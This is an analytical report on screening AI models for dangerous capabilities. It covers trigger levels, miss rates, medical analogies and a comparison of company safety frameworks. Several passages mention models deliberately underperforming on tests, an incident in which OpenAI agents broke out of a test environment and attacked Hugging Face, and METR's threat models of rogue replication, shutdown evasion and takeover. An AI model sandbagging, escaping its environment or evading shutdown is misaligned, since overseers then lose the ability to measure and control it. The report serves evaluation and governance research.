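The hardest term to estimate is p(s), because it depends on how closely general skill and dangerous skill are correlated. As an invented example, suppose that general scores and domain scores both follow normal distributions and are measured in standard deviations from their averages. A model is dangerous if its domain score is at least 2, which is true of about 2.3% of models. The developer tests every model with a general score of at least 1, the trigger level, which is about 16% of models.

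Let r be the correlation between the two scores. Among models with general score s, domain scores average rs and have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). That gives

p(s) = 1 − Φ((2 − rs) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. Averaging over every score below the trigger level gives the share of dangerous models that the screen misses.

| Trigger level | Models tested | Missed at r = 0.9 | Missed at r = 0.7 | Missed at r = 0.5 |
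|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1% | 19% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 31% | Under 0.1% | 6% | 22% |
| 0 | 50% | Under 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 69% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

The screen works very well at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.5, which many social scientists would consider strong, it misses more than 40% of dangerous models. The relevant correlation is the one among the models a developer is choosing between, which may be far lower than the correlation across all models.

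Lowering the trigger level reduces misses, but each further step costs more per dangerous model caught. Suppose there are 1,000 models, the correlation is 0.7, and, for now, the domain test is perfect. About 23 models are dangerous. With the trigger at 1, the developer tests 159 models and catches 18 of the 23. Lowering the trigger to 0.5 adds 150 tests and catches three more. Lowering it to 0 adds about 190 tests and catches one more. At $200,000 a test, the first step costs about $10 million for each extra dangerous model found, and the second about $36 million. Both amounts would be small compared with L if L were $1 billion.

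The next table uses the decision rule to calculate a trigger level. It assumes a correlation of 0.7 and, as before, that a test costs $200,000 and detects danger 80% of the time.

| Loss avoided (L) | Break-even chance | Trigger level | Models tested | Harmless models tested for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.5% | 0.86 | 20% | 9 |
| $100 million | 0.25% | About 0 | 50% | 21 |
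| $1 billion | 0.025% | −0.69 | 76% | 32 |

With the largest loss, the trigger level falls well below the average score, and the screen exempts only about a quarter of the models from testing. Nearly all the tests are then false alarms, which a developer should expect if the harm is grave and the test is comparatively cheap.

The correlation matters about as much as the loss. If L is $100 million, the developer should test 19% of models at a correlation of 0.9, half of them at 0.7, and 81% at 0.5. With no correlation, every model has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous whatever its general score, so the screen is useless and the developer should test every model or none.

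The miss rate also depends on the threshold for calling a model dangerous. At a correlation of 0.7, a trigger at 1 standard deviation misses 19% of dangerous models if the threshold is 2 standard deviations, and about 4% if it is 3. This is because a model with a very high domain score is more likely to have a high general score. General screens should therefore be better at catching extreme capabilities than moderate ones, as long as both arise from the same process.

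The illustration's main weakness is that it assumes a bell curve, which does not allow for a developer deliberately training a mediocre model on virology or network intrusion. With r at 0.9, the formula gives a model of average general ability less than one chance in 400,000 of being dangerous, which is not credible. If just one in 1,000 average models were dangerous because of such training, p(0) would be at least 0.1%, four times the break-even chance for a $1 billion loss. The formula can help a developer compare trigger levels, but rare specialized models may account for most of the real risk at low scores.

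### Leaving a margin for growth

The calculation so far treats a model's score as fixed, but developers keep training their models and releasing new ones. A model that scores just below the trigger level may have a much more capable successor by the next screen, so the trigger level needs a safety margin below the score at which danger is thought to begin.

If scores grow at a steady rate, the developer can calculate the margin. Suppose danger begins at a task horizon of 16 hours, the horizon doubles every four months, and the developer screens every six months. Between two screens the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The trigger level must therefore be 16 / 2.8, or about 5.7 hours, so that a model below it stays under 16 hours until the next screen. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the growth factor is about 4.1 and the trigger level drops to 3.9 hours.

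| Time between screens | Trigger level, doubling every four months | Trigger level, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13.5 hours | 12.6 hours |
| 3 months | 9.5 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 6 months | 5.7 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 12 months | 2.0 hours | 0.9 hours |

More frequent screening allows a much higher trigger level, which means fewer domain tests. Annual screening hardly works at these speeds, because the trigger would have to be set at two hours or less.

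The interval should extend past the next screen to the point when the developer is ready to act. Measuring a task horizon takes METR at least one to two weeks, and a thorough domain test can take just as long. Allowing an extra month for both lowers the six-month trigger levels to about 4.8 and 3.0 hours. The domain test may also fail to detect the danger the first time. In the illustration by Bova and colleagues, when the weaker tests detect a crossing at all, they do so an average of 1.5 steps of AI progress late. The average delay is 0.5 steps for tests with four times the detection rate.

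The margin also has to cover measurement error. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the developer should halve the trigger level again, from 5.7 hours to about 2.8. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was more than four times the central estimate, so even halving might not be enough. Assuming the worst case for both growth and measurement is deliberately pessimistic, because the two are unlikely to occur together for the same model. A developer with good data on each could estimate the joint risk and accept a smaller margin.

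People also get better at using a model after its release, as they find better prompts and tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving some room for this, or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited time. A time limit seems better for a screen, because it is hard to predict how much a new tool will add, while rescreening an old model with current tools takes relatively little work.

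No fixed margin between the trigger level and the danger level is safe against a sudden jump in capability. An average doubling time hides the steps between releases, and one large step could carry a model past both levels. Bova and colleagues also suggest that danger may follow an S-shaped curve as general capability grows, changing little for a long time and then rising quickly. A margin based on the flat part of that curve would be too small. The Forum notes that developers who raise capability in small, planned increments usually face fewer such surprises, though small increments create a different problem when the trigger is relative.

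### Absolute and relative triggers

The examples so far use an absolute trigger, which is a fixed score such as four hours. A relative trigger compares the new model with an earlier one and requires domain tests if the new model is notably better.

An absolute trigger is easy to state and easy for outsiders to check, but it goes out of date quickly. In late 2025, a developer with a four-hour trigger and a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 would soon have been testing every flagship model it made, and the screen would have saved money only on its smaller models. Changes to how the metric is measured can also change what a given score means. In early 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A framework with an absolute trigger therefore has to specify which version of the metric it uses and what happens when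 that version changes.

A relative trigger rises as frontier models improve and is less affected by such changes, provided that the developer measures both models in the same way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers may decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a set increase in performance or a set period of time, however far the model seems to be from danger. A fixed percentage increase does not account for how close the model is to a threshold. The Forum considers modest gains acceptable without deeper tests when a model is far from a threshold, but warns that close to one, even a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards it.

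The larger risk is in the choice of reference model. Suppose a developer has fully tested a model with a two-hour horizon and will test again whenever the horizon doubles. Suppose also that each new release has a horizon 50% longer than the one before.

| Release | Task horizon | Compared with previous release | Compared with last domain-tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 1.5 times, no test | 1.5 times, no test |
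| 2 | 4.5 hours | 1.5 times, no test | 2.25 times, test |
| 3 | 6.8 hours | 1.5 times, no test | 1.5 times, no test |
| 4 | 10.1 hours | 1.5 times, no test | 2.25 times, test |
| 5 | 15.2 hours | 1.5 times, no test | 1.5 times, no test |

If the developer always compares a release with its predecessor, the horizon grows more than sevenfold without a single domain test. The developer has to compare each release with the last model that went through domain tests instead. A time limit also helps, because it forces a test even if each improvement is too small to trigger one.

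Medical regulation provides examples of a moving reference. Under one US procedure, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, which may itself have been cleared in the same way. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain. A test for identifying the origin of a tumour was cleared in 2008 by comparison with software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software had relied on a comparison with a screening kit for illicit drugs. Their common feature was that a computer matched samples against a database. According to *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, the median surgical mesh cleared between 2013 and 2015 could be traced back through 33 earlier devices over about seven generations.

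Something similar can happen even with a full test at every step. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly worse drug can pass a trial against the standard treatment and then become the standard for the next trial. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted difference partly on the original trials against placebo. An AI developer would risk the same drift if it judged each model by whether it was no more dangerous than the last one. To avoid this, the domain test has to compare the model with the capability threshold itself, even if a relative trigger prompted the test.

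Developers should probably not treat every low score as reassuring, whichever trigger they use. The Frontier Model Forum says an unexpectedly low result may also call for more thorough testing, because the setup may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. An obvious case would be a new model that scores well below its predecessor on the same tasks.

### Why the miss rate is hard to learn

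A developer who starts with a cautious trigger level and adjusts it as results come in will be learning from a skewed sample, because almost all the results come from models above the trigger. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises whenever the result of a cheap test determines who gets an expensive one.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Imaging finds something abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, imaging appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

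The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 patients in the abnormal group have cancer, about 67 of the full 100 probably do. If 5 of 40 in the normal group have it, about 50 of the full 400 probably do. Imaging therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The simple count was far too high because it included most of the patients with abnormal images but only a tenth of the others.

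The correction depends heavily on very few people. If the 40 biopsies in the normal group had found two cancers, the corrected figure would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. These studies estimated the screen's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study of 100 people.

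The problem is usually worse for AI models. If nobody runs domain tests below the trigger level, there are no results to scale up, so no correction is possible. In the earlier illustration with a correlation of 0.5, a screen with its trigger at 1 misses 42% of dangerous models. Yet every dangerous model the developer knew about would have scored above the trigger, so the screen would look perfect. The developer would also have no direct evidence about p(s) below the trigger level, which it needs to decide whether to lower the trigger. It would have to extrapolate from higher-scoring models, and that extrapolation is most likely to be wrong for the rare specialists.

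Prostate cancer screening shows how such records can mislead. Doctors measure a protein called PSA in the blood and traditionally recommended a biopsy only above about 4 nanograms per millilitre. PBS (2003), reporting on a study led by Rinaa Punglia, said that the test missed 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men, and that doctors had overestimated its accuracy because they did not routinely check results that looked healthy. Those estimates relied on a statistical correction.

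A prevention trial provided more direct evidence, because its researchers recommended a biopsy to every man who had not been diagnosed with cancer after seven years, whatever his PSA level. About two-thirds of the 8,575 men analysed had at least one biopsy. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, by Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, used the results to show how different trigger levels would have performed.

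| PSA trigger level (ng/ml) | Cancers caught | Healthy men sent for biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 6.2% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 13.3% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 27.5% |
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 61.1% |

At the level closest to the traditional one, the PSA test missed nearly four cancers in five. No level produced both few missed cancers and few false alarms. The test was better at distinguishing the most aggressive cancers, which matter most, but these were a small share of the total, so the overall miss rate probably understates how well it detected them. To make a similar table for AI models, a developer would likewise have to run dangerous capability tests on some models that its screen would exempt.

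It also matters how the developer chooses which low-scoring models to test. Standard corrections assume that only the screening result affected which models got the definitive test. If a developer tests a low-scoring model because someone noticed a lot of virology in its training data, that model is more likely to be dangerous than others with similar scores. Extrapolating from such models to all low-scoring models would overestimate the number of dangerous models the screen missed, but excluding them would leave out the missed cases that people had good reason to suspect.

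## How company frameworks and European rules use a screen

Several large developers have published rules for deciding which models get domain tests, but few set a numerical threshold. Some developers look at general capability, some at benchmarks in the dangerous domain, and some at how much a model has improved since the last full tests. Others rely mostly on their staff's judgement.

### General capability

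Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, has the screen most like those in the earlier examples. Microsoft calls it a leading indicator assessment, and it consists of benchmarks for six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and a combined category of autonomy, planning and tool use. Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" then goes through a deeper assessment, in which testers work on elicitation and rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each dangerous domain. Microsoft has to add safeguards before releasing a model rated high or critical.

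Microsoft only uses a benchmark if the best models typically score below 70% on it. This keeps saturated tests out of the screen, but Microsoft has to replace each benchmark once models do well on it, so a fixed score could not serve as the trigger for long. Microsoft publishes no trigger level. Suppose the best models in the world score 65% on one of the benchmarks. A model at 62% clearly has frontier capabilities and a model at 15% clearly doesn't, but an outsider can't predict how Microsoft would classify a model at 45%.

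Microsoft screens a model at four points: during pre-training (the first and usually longest phase of training), after pre-training, after the later training that makes the model useful, and before deployment. It then repeats the screen at least every six months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a deployed model. In the earlier calculation, which assumed that task horizons double every four months, screening every six months required a trigger level just over a third of the danger level. Microsoft has not published its trigger level, so outsiders cannot check whether it leaves that much margin.

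Microsoft applies its screen only to models that fall under frontier AI laws in the EU, California or New York, and to models that it fine-tunes using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If it doesn't know that figure for another company's model, it assumes 10²⁵ operations. A team could probably teach a model a good deal of virology with far less than a third, and the fine-tuning rule would not then require a screen. Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability, but only for models that have already had one.

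Microsoft describes using fine-tuning, better prompts and teams of cooperating agents to elicit a model's full ability, but only in its account of the deeper assessment. If the first stage uses a simpler setup, some models will look weaker than they are and won't get that assessment.

Microsoft has the clearest general screen, but it does not plan to rely on general benchmarks permanently. It calls them the most useful leading indicator "currently" and intends to move the screen towards direct tests of weapons, cyber and autonomy skills as those tests mature. This suggests that Microsoft uses general scores mainly because good, cheap domain tests aren't available yet.

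Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, committed to a numerical trigger in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024). If a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the company would have to put a full system of dangerous capability evaluations in place before substantial further development or public release. It could use private coding benchmarks as an alternative trigger.

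Anyone with access to a model can check whether it scores 50% on a public benchmark, so this rule is much easier to enforce than Microsoft's. But leading models had passed 50% by early 2025, so the trigger now catches almost every new frontier model and doesn't separate them. The maintainers of LiveCodeBench also keep adding problems, so the 50% threshold means little unless the developer names a version. A coding score is also, at best, indirect evidence of a model's abilities in biology.

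### Benchmarks in the dangerous domain

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, screens more directly for hazardous capabilities. Under its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), it first runs benchmarks relevant to a hazardous capability and compares the results with those of an outside organisation's model. If the outside model is definitively below the capability threshold and G42's model scores lower, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If these preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous capability, G42 runs in-depth ones. Meta also runs initial evaluations in the risk domains before deciding how much further testing to do.

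This is the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessment with another developer's model as the reference. It saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, and it should identify a model whose virology skills are stronger than its general score suggests, provided the benchmarks cover the relevant skills. However, the comparison is only as reliable as the outside developer's tests, and G42 would need to put similar effort into elicitation for both models.

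Safe reference models are also becoming harder to find at the frontier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains that the company has treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Such a model can't serve as a definitively safe reference. A developer using G42's method would therefore have to compare its new models with older, weaker ones. It would exempt fewer new models over time, which seems like the right way for a screen to change.

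### Growth since the last full test

Naver, a South Korean internet company, uses a relative trigger. In its *AI Safety Framework* (2024), it commits to assessing its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Naver does not explain how to recognise such an increase directly, but suggests using the amount of computation as an indicator.

Anthropic had a more precise rule of this kind until February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first ran a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be comprehensively tested. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order comprehensive tests at their discretion. For any other model,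 Anthropic considered that "no further testing is necessary".

Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the extra training computation that would have produced it. Suppose a new model is trained with the same amount of computation as the old one, but better data and algorithms make it perform as well as the old one would have with five times as much. Its effective compute has risen fivefold, so Anthropic would have had to run the comprehensive tests, which a rule based on raw computation would not have required.

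Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted mix of data relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. That makes the rule partly a domain screen, but averaging can still hide a jump in one domain. Suppose, for example, that the mix gives biology and coding equal weight and averages them on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute rises tenfold for biology and stays the same for coding, the average rise is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which is below the trigger. Anthropic acknowledged that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that how to measure it was an open research question.

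It used calendar time for the other condition because it had no metric for the effects of fine-tuning and elicitation. This stopgap may have mattered more than the fourfold rule. As an example of a normal pace of progress, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a threefold yearly increase in computation combined with a threefold improvement in algorithms, or ninefold growth in effective compute. The time needed for a k-fold rise is then

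12 × ln k / ln 9 months

| Pace of progress | Time to rise fourfold (Anthropic's trigger) | Time to rise sixfold (Naver's trigger) |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 81-fold a year (twice as fast) | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

(For the second row, ln 81 replaces ln 9.) At the slower pace, both developers would reach their time limit first. At the faster pace, Anthropic's fourfold rule would apply before its six-month limit, while Naver would still reach its three-month limit first. A growth trigger mostly protects against unusually fast progress, since the time limit ordinarily comes first.

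Anthropic originally tested every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. A longer interval needs a larger safety margin, but it may still be better if the extra time goes into elicitation, because poorly elicited tests every three months could repeatedly miss the same danger.

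The first version of the policy also specified a sixfold buffer between the level at which models are tested and the level at which they become dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It now believes that the current science of evaluations cannot support a precise buffer.

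### What replaced Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July no longer contains the fourfold rule. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also has 30 days to publish one after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

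This is less precise than the old rule, since Anthropic gives no number for "significantly". But it is better for models below the trigger. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could stop after the preliminary assessment. Now each Risk Report must include evaluation results for every publicly deployed model it covers, although Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. The weakness is that a model released just after one report might be in public use for about half a year before the next, with only Anthropic's judgement that it was not significantly more capable.

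### Judgement

Google DeepMind also compares later versions of a model with earlier ones without setting a numerical threshold. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it carries out a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a "material increase in performance", and it decides which increases are material. The criterion of new capabilities is useful because, as the Frontier Model Forum warned, a model can gain a dangerous skill without doing much better overall.

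OpenAI screens for danger more directly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks existing safeguards do not address. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI staff use it. They also include major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it.

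Once a model is in scope, OpenAI runs automated tests of its biological, cyber and AI research skills, which it calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside testers or laboratory trials. OpenAI therefore has a numerical screen between its automated domain tests and its deep dives, but it does not publish the numbers in the framework. It uses judgement to make the earlier decision about whether to run any of these tests.

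The "plausible chance" test has an advantage over general benchmarks, because staff can consider anything they know about a model, including its training data. If they know that a weak model was trained heavily on virology, they can put it in scope. But they have to estimate the chance of danger before measuring it, and OpenAI doesn't define "plausible". The break-even chances calculated earlier ranged from one in 40 to one in 4,000, and reasonable people could easily disagree about whether one in 400 is plausible.

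If a model has not reached OpenAI's High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This assumption makes sense for compression, which rarely adds skills, but is weaker for fine-tuning, which is often meant to improve one skill. OpenAI would need at least some domain-specific test results to notice such an improvement.

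*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new version for revealing almost nothing about the evaluations and says it "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair if a framework is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do. OpenAI describes the sequence of decisions clearly, but an outsider with the same test results could not work out what it would decide.

### OpenAI's promised revision

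In August 2026, OpenAI promised to change its Preparedness Framework. In July its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cyber. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* described this as a rewrite, though OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the document.

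OpenAI apparently kept using the 2025 version of its framework for some time. *Path to Astra*, which classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, still directed readers to that version, although OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI still used the Critical rating in November, for GPT-6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

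OpenAI's practice has changed more than its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before external release. A review at each stage would leave less room to exempt a frontier model by judging it out of scope. It also addresses dangers that a screen before release would catch too late, such as the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing.

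OpenAI also introduced a general trigger that, unlike the screens discussed so far, leads straight to a safeguard without a domain test in between. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is of "Sol capability or higher" (Sol is one of its earlier models). A false alarm uses extra computing power, roughly 20% of the amount being monitored, but doesn't prevent a customer from using the model. A crude trigger is therefore easier to justify here than for safeguards that refuse scientists' questions.

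| Developer and version | What it measures | What triggers more work | What follows | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2026) | Six general abilities | "Frontier capabilities" | Deeper assessment in each domain | Four points in development, then at least every six months |
| Magic (2024) | Coding | Over 50% on LiveCodeBench | Full system of dangerous capability tests | After training runs |
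| G42 (2025) | Domain benchmarks | Failure to show that the model is below a threshold | In-depth domain tests | At points throughout the model's life |
| Naver (2024) | Performance, with computation as an indicator | Sixfold increase or three months | Risk assessment | Every three months or sooner |
| Anthropic (2025) | Effective compute and time | Fourfold increase or six months | Comprehensive domain tests | As triggered |
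| Anthropic (2026) | Judgement about capability and risk | "Significantly more capable" | Separate public risk analysis | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Judgement about new versions | New capabilities or "material increase in performance" | Another risk assessment | With qualifying new versions |
| OpenAI (2025) | Judgement about possible danger | "Plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | Automated domain tests, then a deep dive if needed | With each deployment in scope |

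### The European Code of Practice

European rules give a low score much less weight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models have additional duties. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined.

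Under Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter, developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. These evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Developers choose the trigger points and can base them on time, training computation, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and what its tools let it do. Depending on the results, a developer may have to test more broadly or in more depth, or start a full risk assessment. Even if the scores are low, it must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the European market.

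The screen can bring a full assessment forward or add another one after release, but it cannot cancel the pre-release assessment. If a lighter evaluation during training misses a dangerous capability, the developer should have another chance to find it before the public gets access. The remaining risk is mostly inside the company, where staff may already be using the model, and after release, when developers return to lighter checks.

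OpenAI applies this rather loosely. It says it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. It uses the results to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report, the document in which a developer justifies its risk assessment. Suspecting that risks have changed is a sensible reason to test, but it shouldn't be the main one, because a routine check is meant to find changes nobody suspected.

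For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. The first exemption requires some measurement of capabilities, so a weak lighter-touch evaluation could lead OpenAI to leave an outdated report in place.

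The "similarly safe or safer" category works like G42's screen with more conditions. A developer compares its new model with a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable and which it knows well enough to compare. The new model must score no higher than the reference on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also create no new risk scenario and have no known difference that could be expected to increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip some of the more demanding requirements, including independent external evaluation. The benchmarks concern the specific risk, so a developer couldn't qualify just by showing that its model is weak in general.

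It is unclear how Microsoft combines its screen with the Code. Microsoft runs the leading indicator assessment on every model that falls under the AI Act's frontier requirements, but runs the deeper assessment only if the model shows frontier capabilities. The Code, however, requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment for each of these models before releasing it in Europe. Microsoft might handle the weaker models through the "similarly safe" category, but it doesn't explain this in its framework.

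### Models that received less testing

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the model's better performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.2% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

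Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied in May that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3. The two sides were comparing GPT-4.1 with different models. GPT-4.1 was a large step up from GPT-4o but weaker than o3, which OpenAI released two days after GPT-4.1 and judged to be below its High thresholds. If the comparison should be with the strongest model that has been through domain tests, OpenAI had the better argument.

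Without a published report on GPT-4.1, outsiders still had little means of checking this. A model can be weaker than o3 overall but stronger in one respect. GPT-4.1, for example, could take in about a million tokens (pieces of text) at once, several times more than o3. Results from dangerous capability tests could have helped show whether that mattered for any dangerous task. OpenAI may have run such tests, but the public could not see them. OpenAI's 2025 framework, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, covers "every frontier model" but does not define the term.

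Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4. It judged that the new model was not "notably more capable" by either the fourfold or the six-month criterion, so its policy did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic published this reasoning in an addendum to the system card and said that it had voluntarily run some automated tests.

This decision was easier to defend than OpenAI's because Anthropic had written down the criteria beforehand. A mistake would also have done less damage than usual. Opus 4.1 had the same stronger safeguards as Opus 4, so Anthropic was relying on the screen mainly to rule out the next threshold. The voluntary tests provided some protection against an unexpected jump in one domain, but the policy did not require them.

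In 2026 a similar comparison led Anthropic to do more work. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published the first in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but it was finding this increasingly difficult to rule out and thought the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. The comparison of general capability triggered additional analysis because Anthropic no longer fully trusted the domain tests, which is nearly the opposite of the usual reason for a screen.

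### Numbers, checks and models below the trigger

The shortage of numbers is partly deliberate. Anthropic found that specific testing methods can become outdated as research advances, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Magic's 50% trigger is an example of this problem. But when tests change, a developer can publish a new number and the reason for it. If its framework instead uses a phrase such as "material increase", the developer can apply it more leniently without changing the text, and perhaps without noticing.

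Outsiders rarely check the screening decision. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case is in scope. Microsoft brings in qualified outsiders for some evaluations, but only in the deeper assessment that a model reaches after being flagged by the screen. Its framework is also subject to internal audit and board oversight. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office receives developers' frameworks and Model Reports, so it can at least ask why a developer chose its trigger points.

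Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. It requires an outside review of a Risk Report's substance in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or speed up AI progress to a comparable degree. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this "a very high bar". An outsider would therefore not normally examine a decision that a new model was too similar to an old one to need its own analysis.

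Companies differ in how they treat models below the trigger. Microsoft leaves them to its general AI governance programme, which covers all its models but is not designed to find the dangerous capabilities that its framework tracks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that is out of scope gets neither the automated domain tests nor a deep dive. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check its automated tests, but these only help with models already in scope.

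Neither company commits to running domain tests on a sample of the models its screen exempts. Without those tests, they cannot estimate how many dangerous models they miss, for the same reason that doctors overestimated the PSA test. Anthropic's current policy could provide some of the missing evidence, because its Risk Reports must include evaluation results for weaker deployed models as well as the strongest ones. The usefulness of that evidence will depend on whether Anthropic tests the weaker models separately or infers their results from similar ones.

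## Autonomy tests: when screen and target are nearly the same

A screen is most reliable when it measures nearly the same skill as the domain test it stands in for, and the two match most closely for autonomy. To automate AI research, a model has to plan experiments, write code, run it and fix what breaks, for hours or days, without a person stepping in. To keep copies of itself running on servers, it has to do similar work while people try to stop it. The task horizon also depends on finishing long tasks alone, so it measures much of the dangerous skill directly.

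METR's suite includes AI research problems as well as cybersecurity and general software tasks, so a developer that measures a model's time horizon has already run part of an autonomy test. It hasn't run any of a virology test. But the screen and the autonomy test can also fail together, because a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance that lowers a model's horizon will probably lower its score on similar domain tests too.

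The screen doesn't save much time here either. Measuring a model's time horizon alone takes one to two weeks or more. METR's full autonomy evaluations took three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model.

### From a horizon to a judgement about risk

METR used the horizon as its main evidence in both evaluations, so the evaluations show how strong a conclusion a general metric can support in its best domain. METR considered two dangers. The first is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causes capabilities to grow very rapidly. The second is "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and maintains the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and evades shutdown. METR thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably low if a model can do neither, though it acknowledges other routes, such as sabotage inside an AI company.

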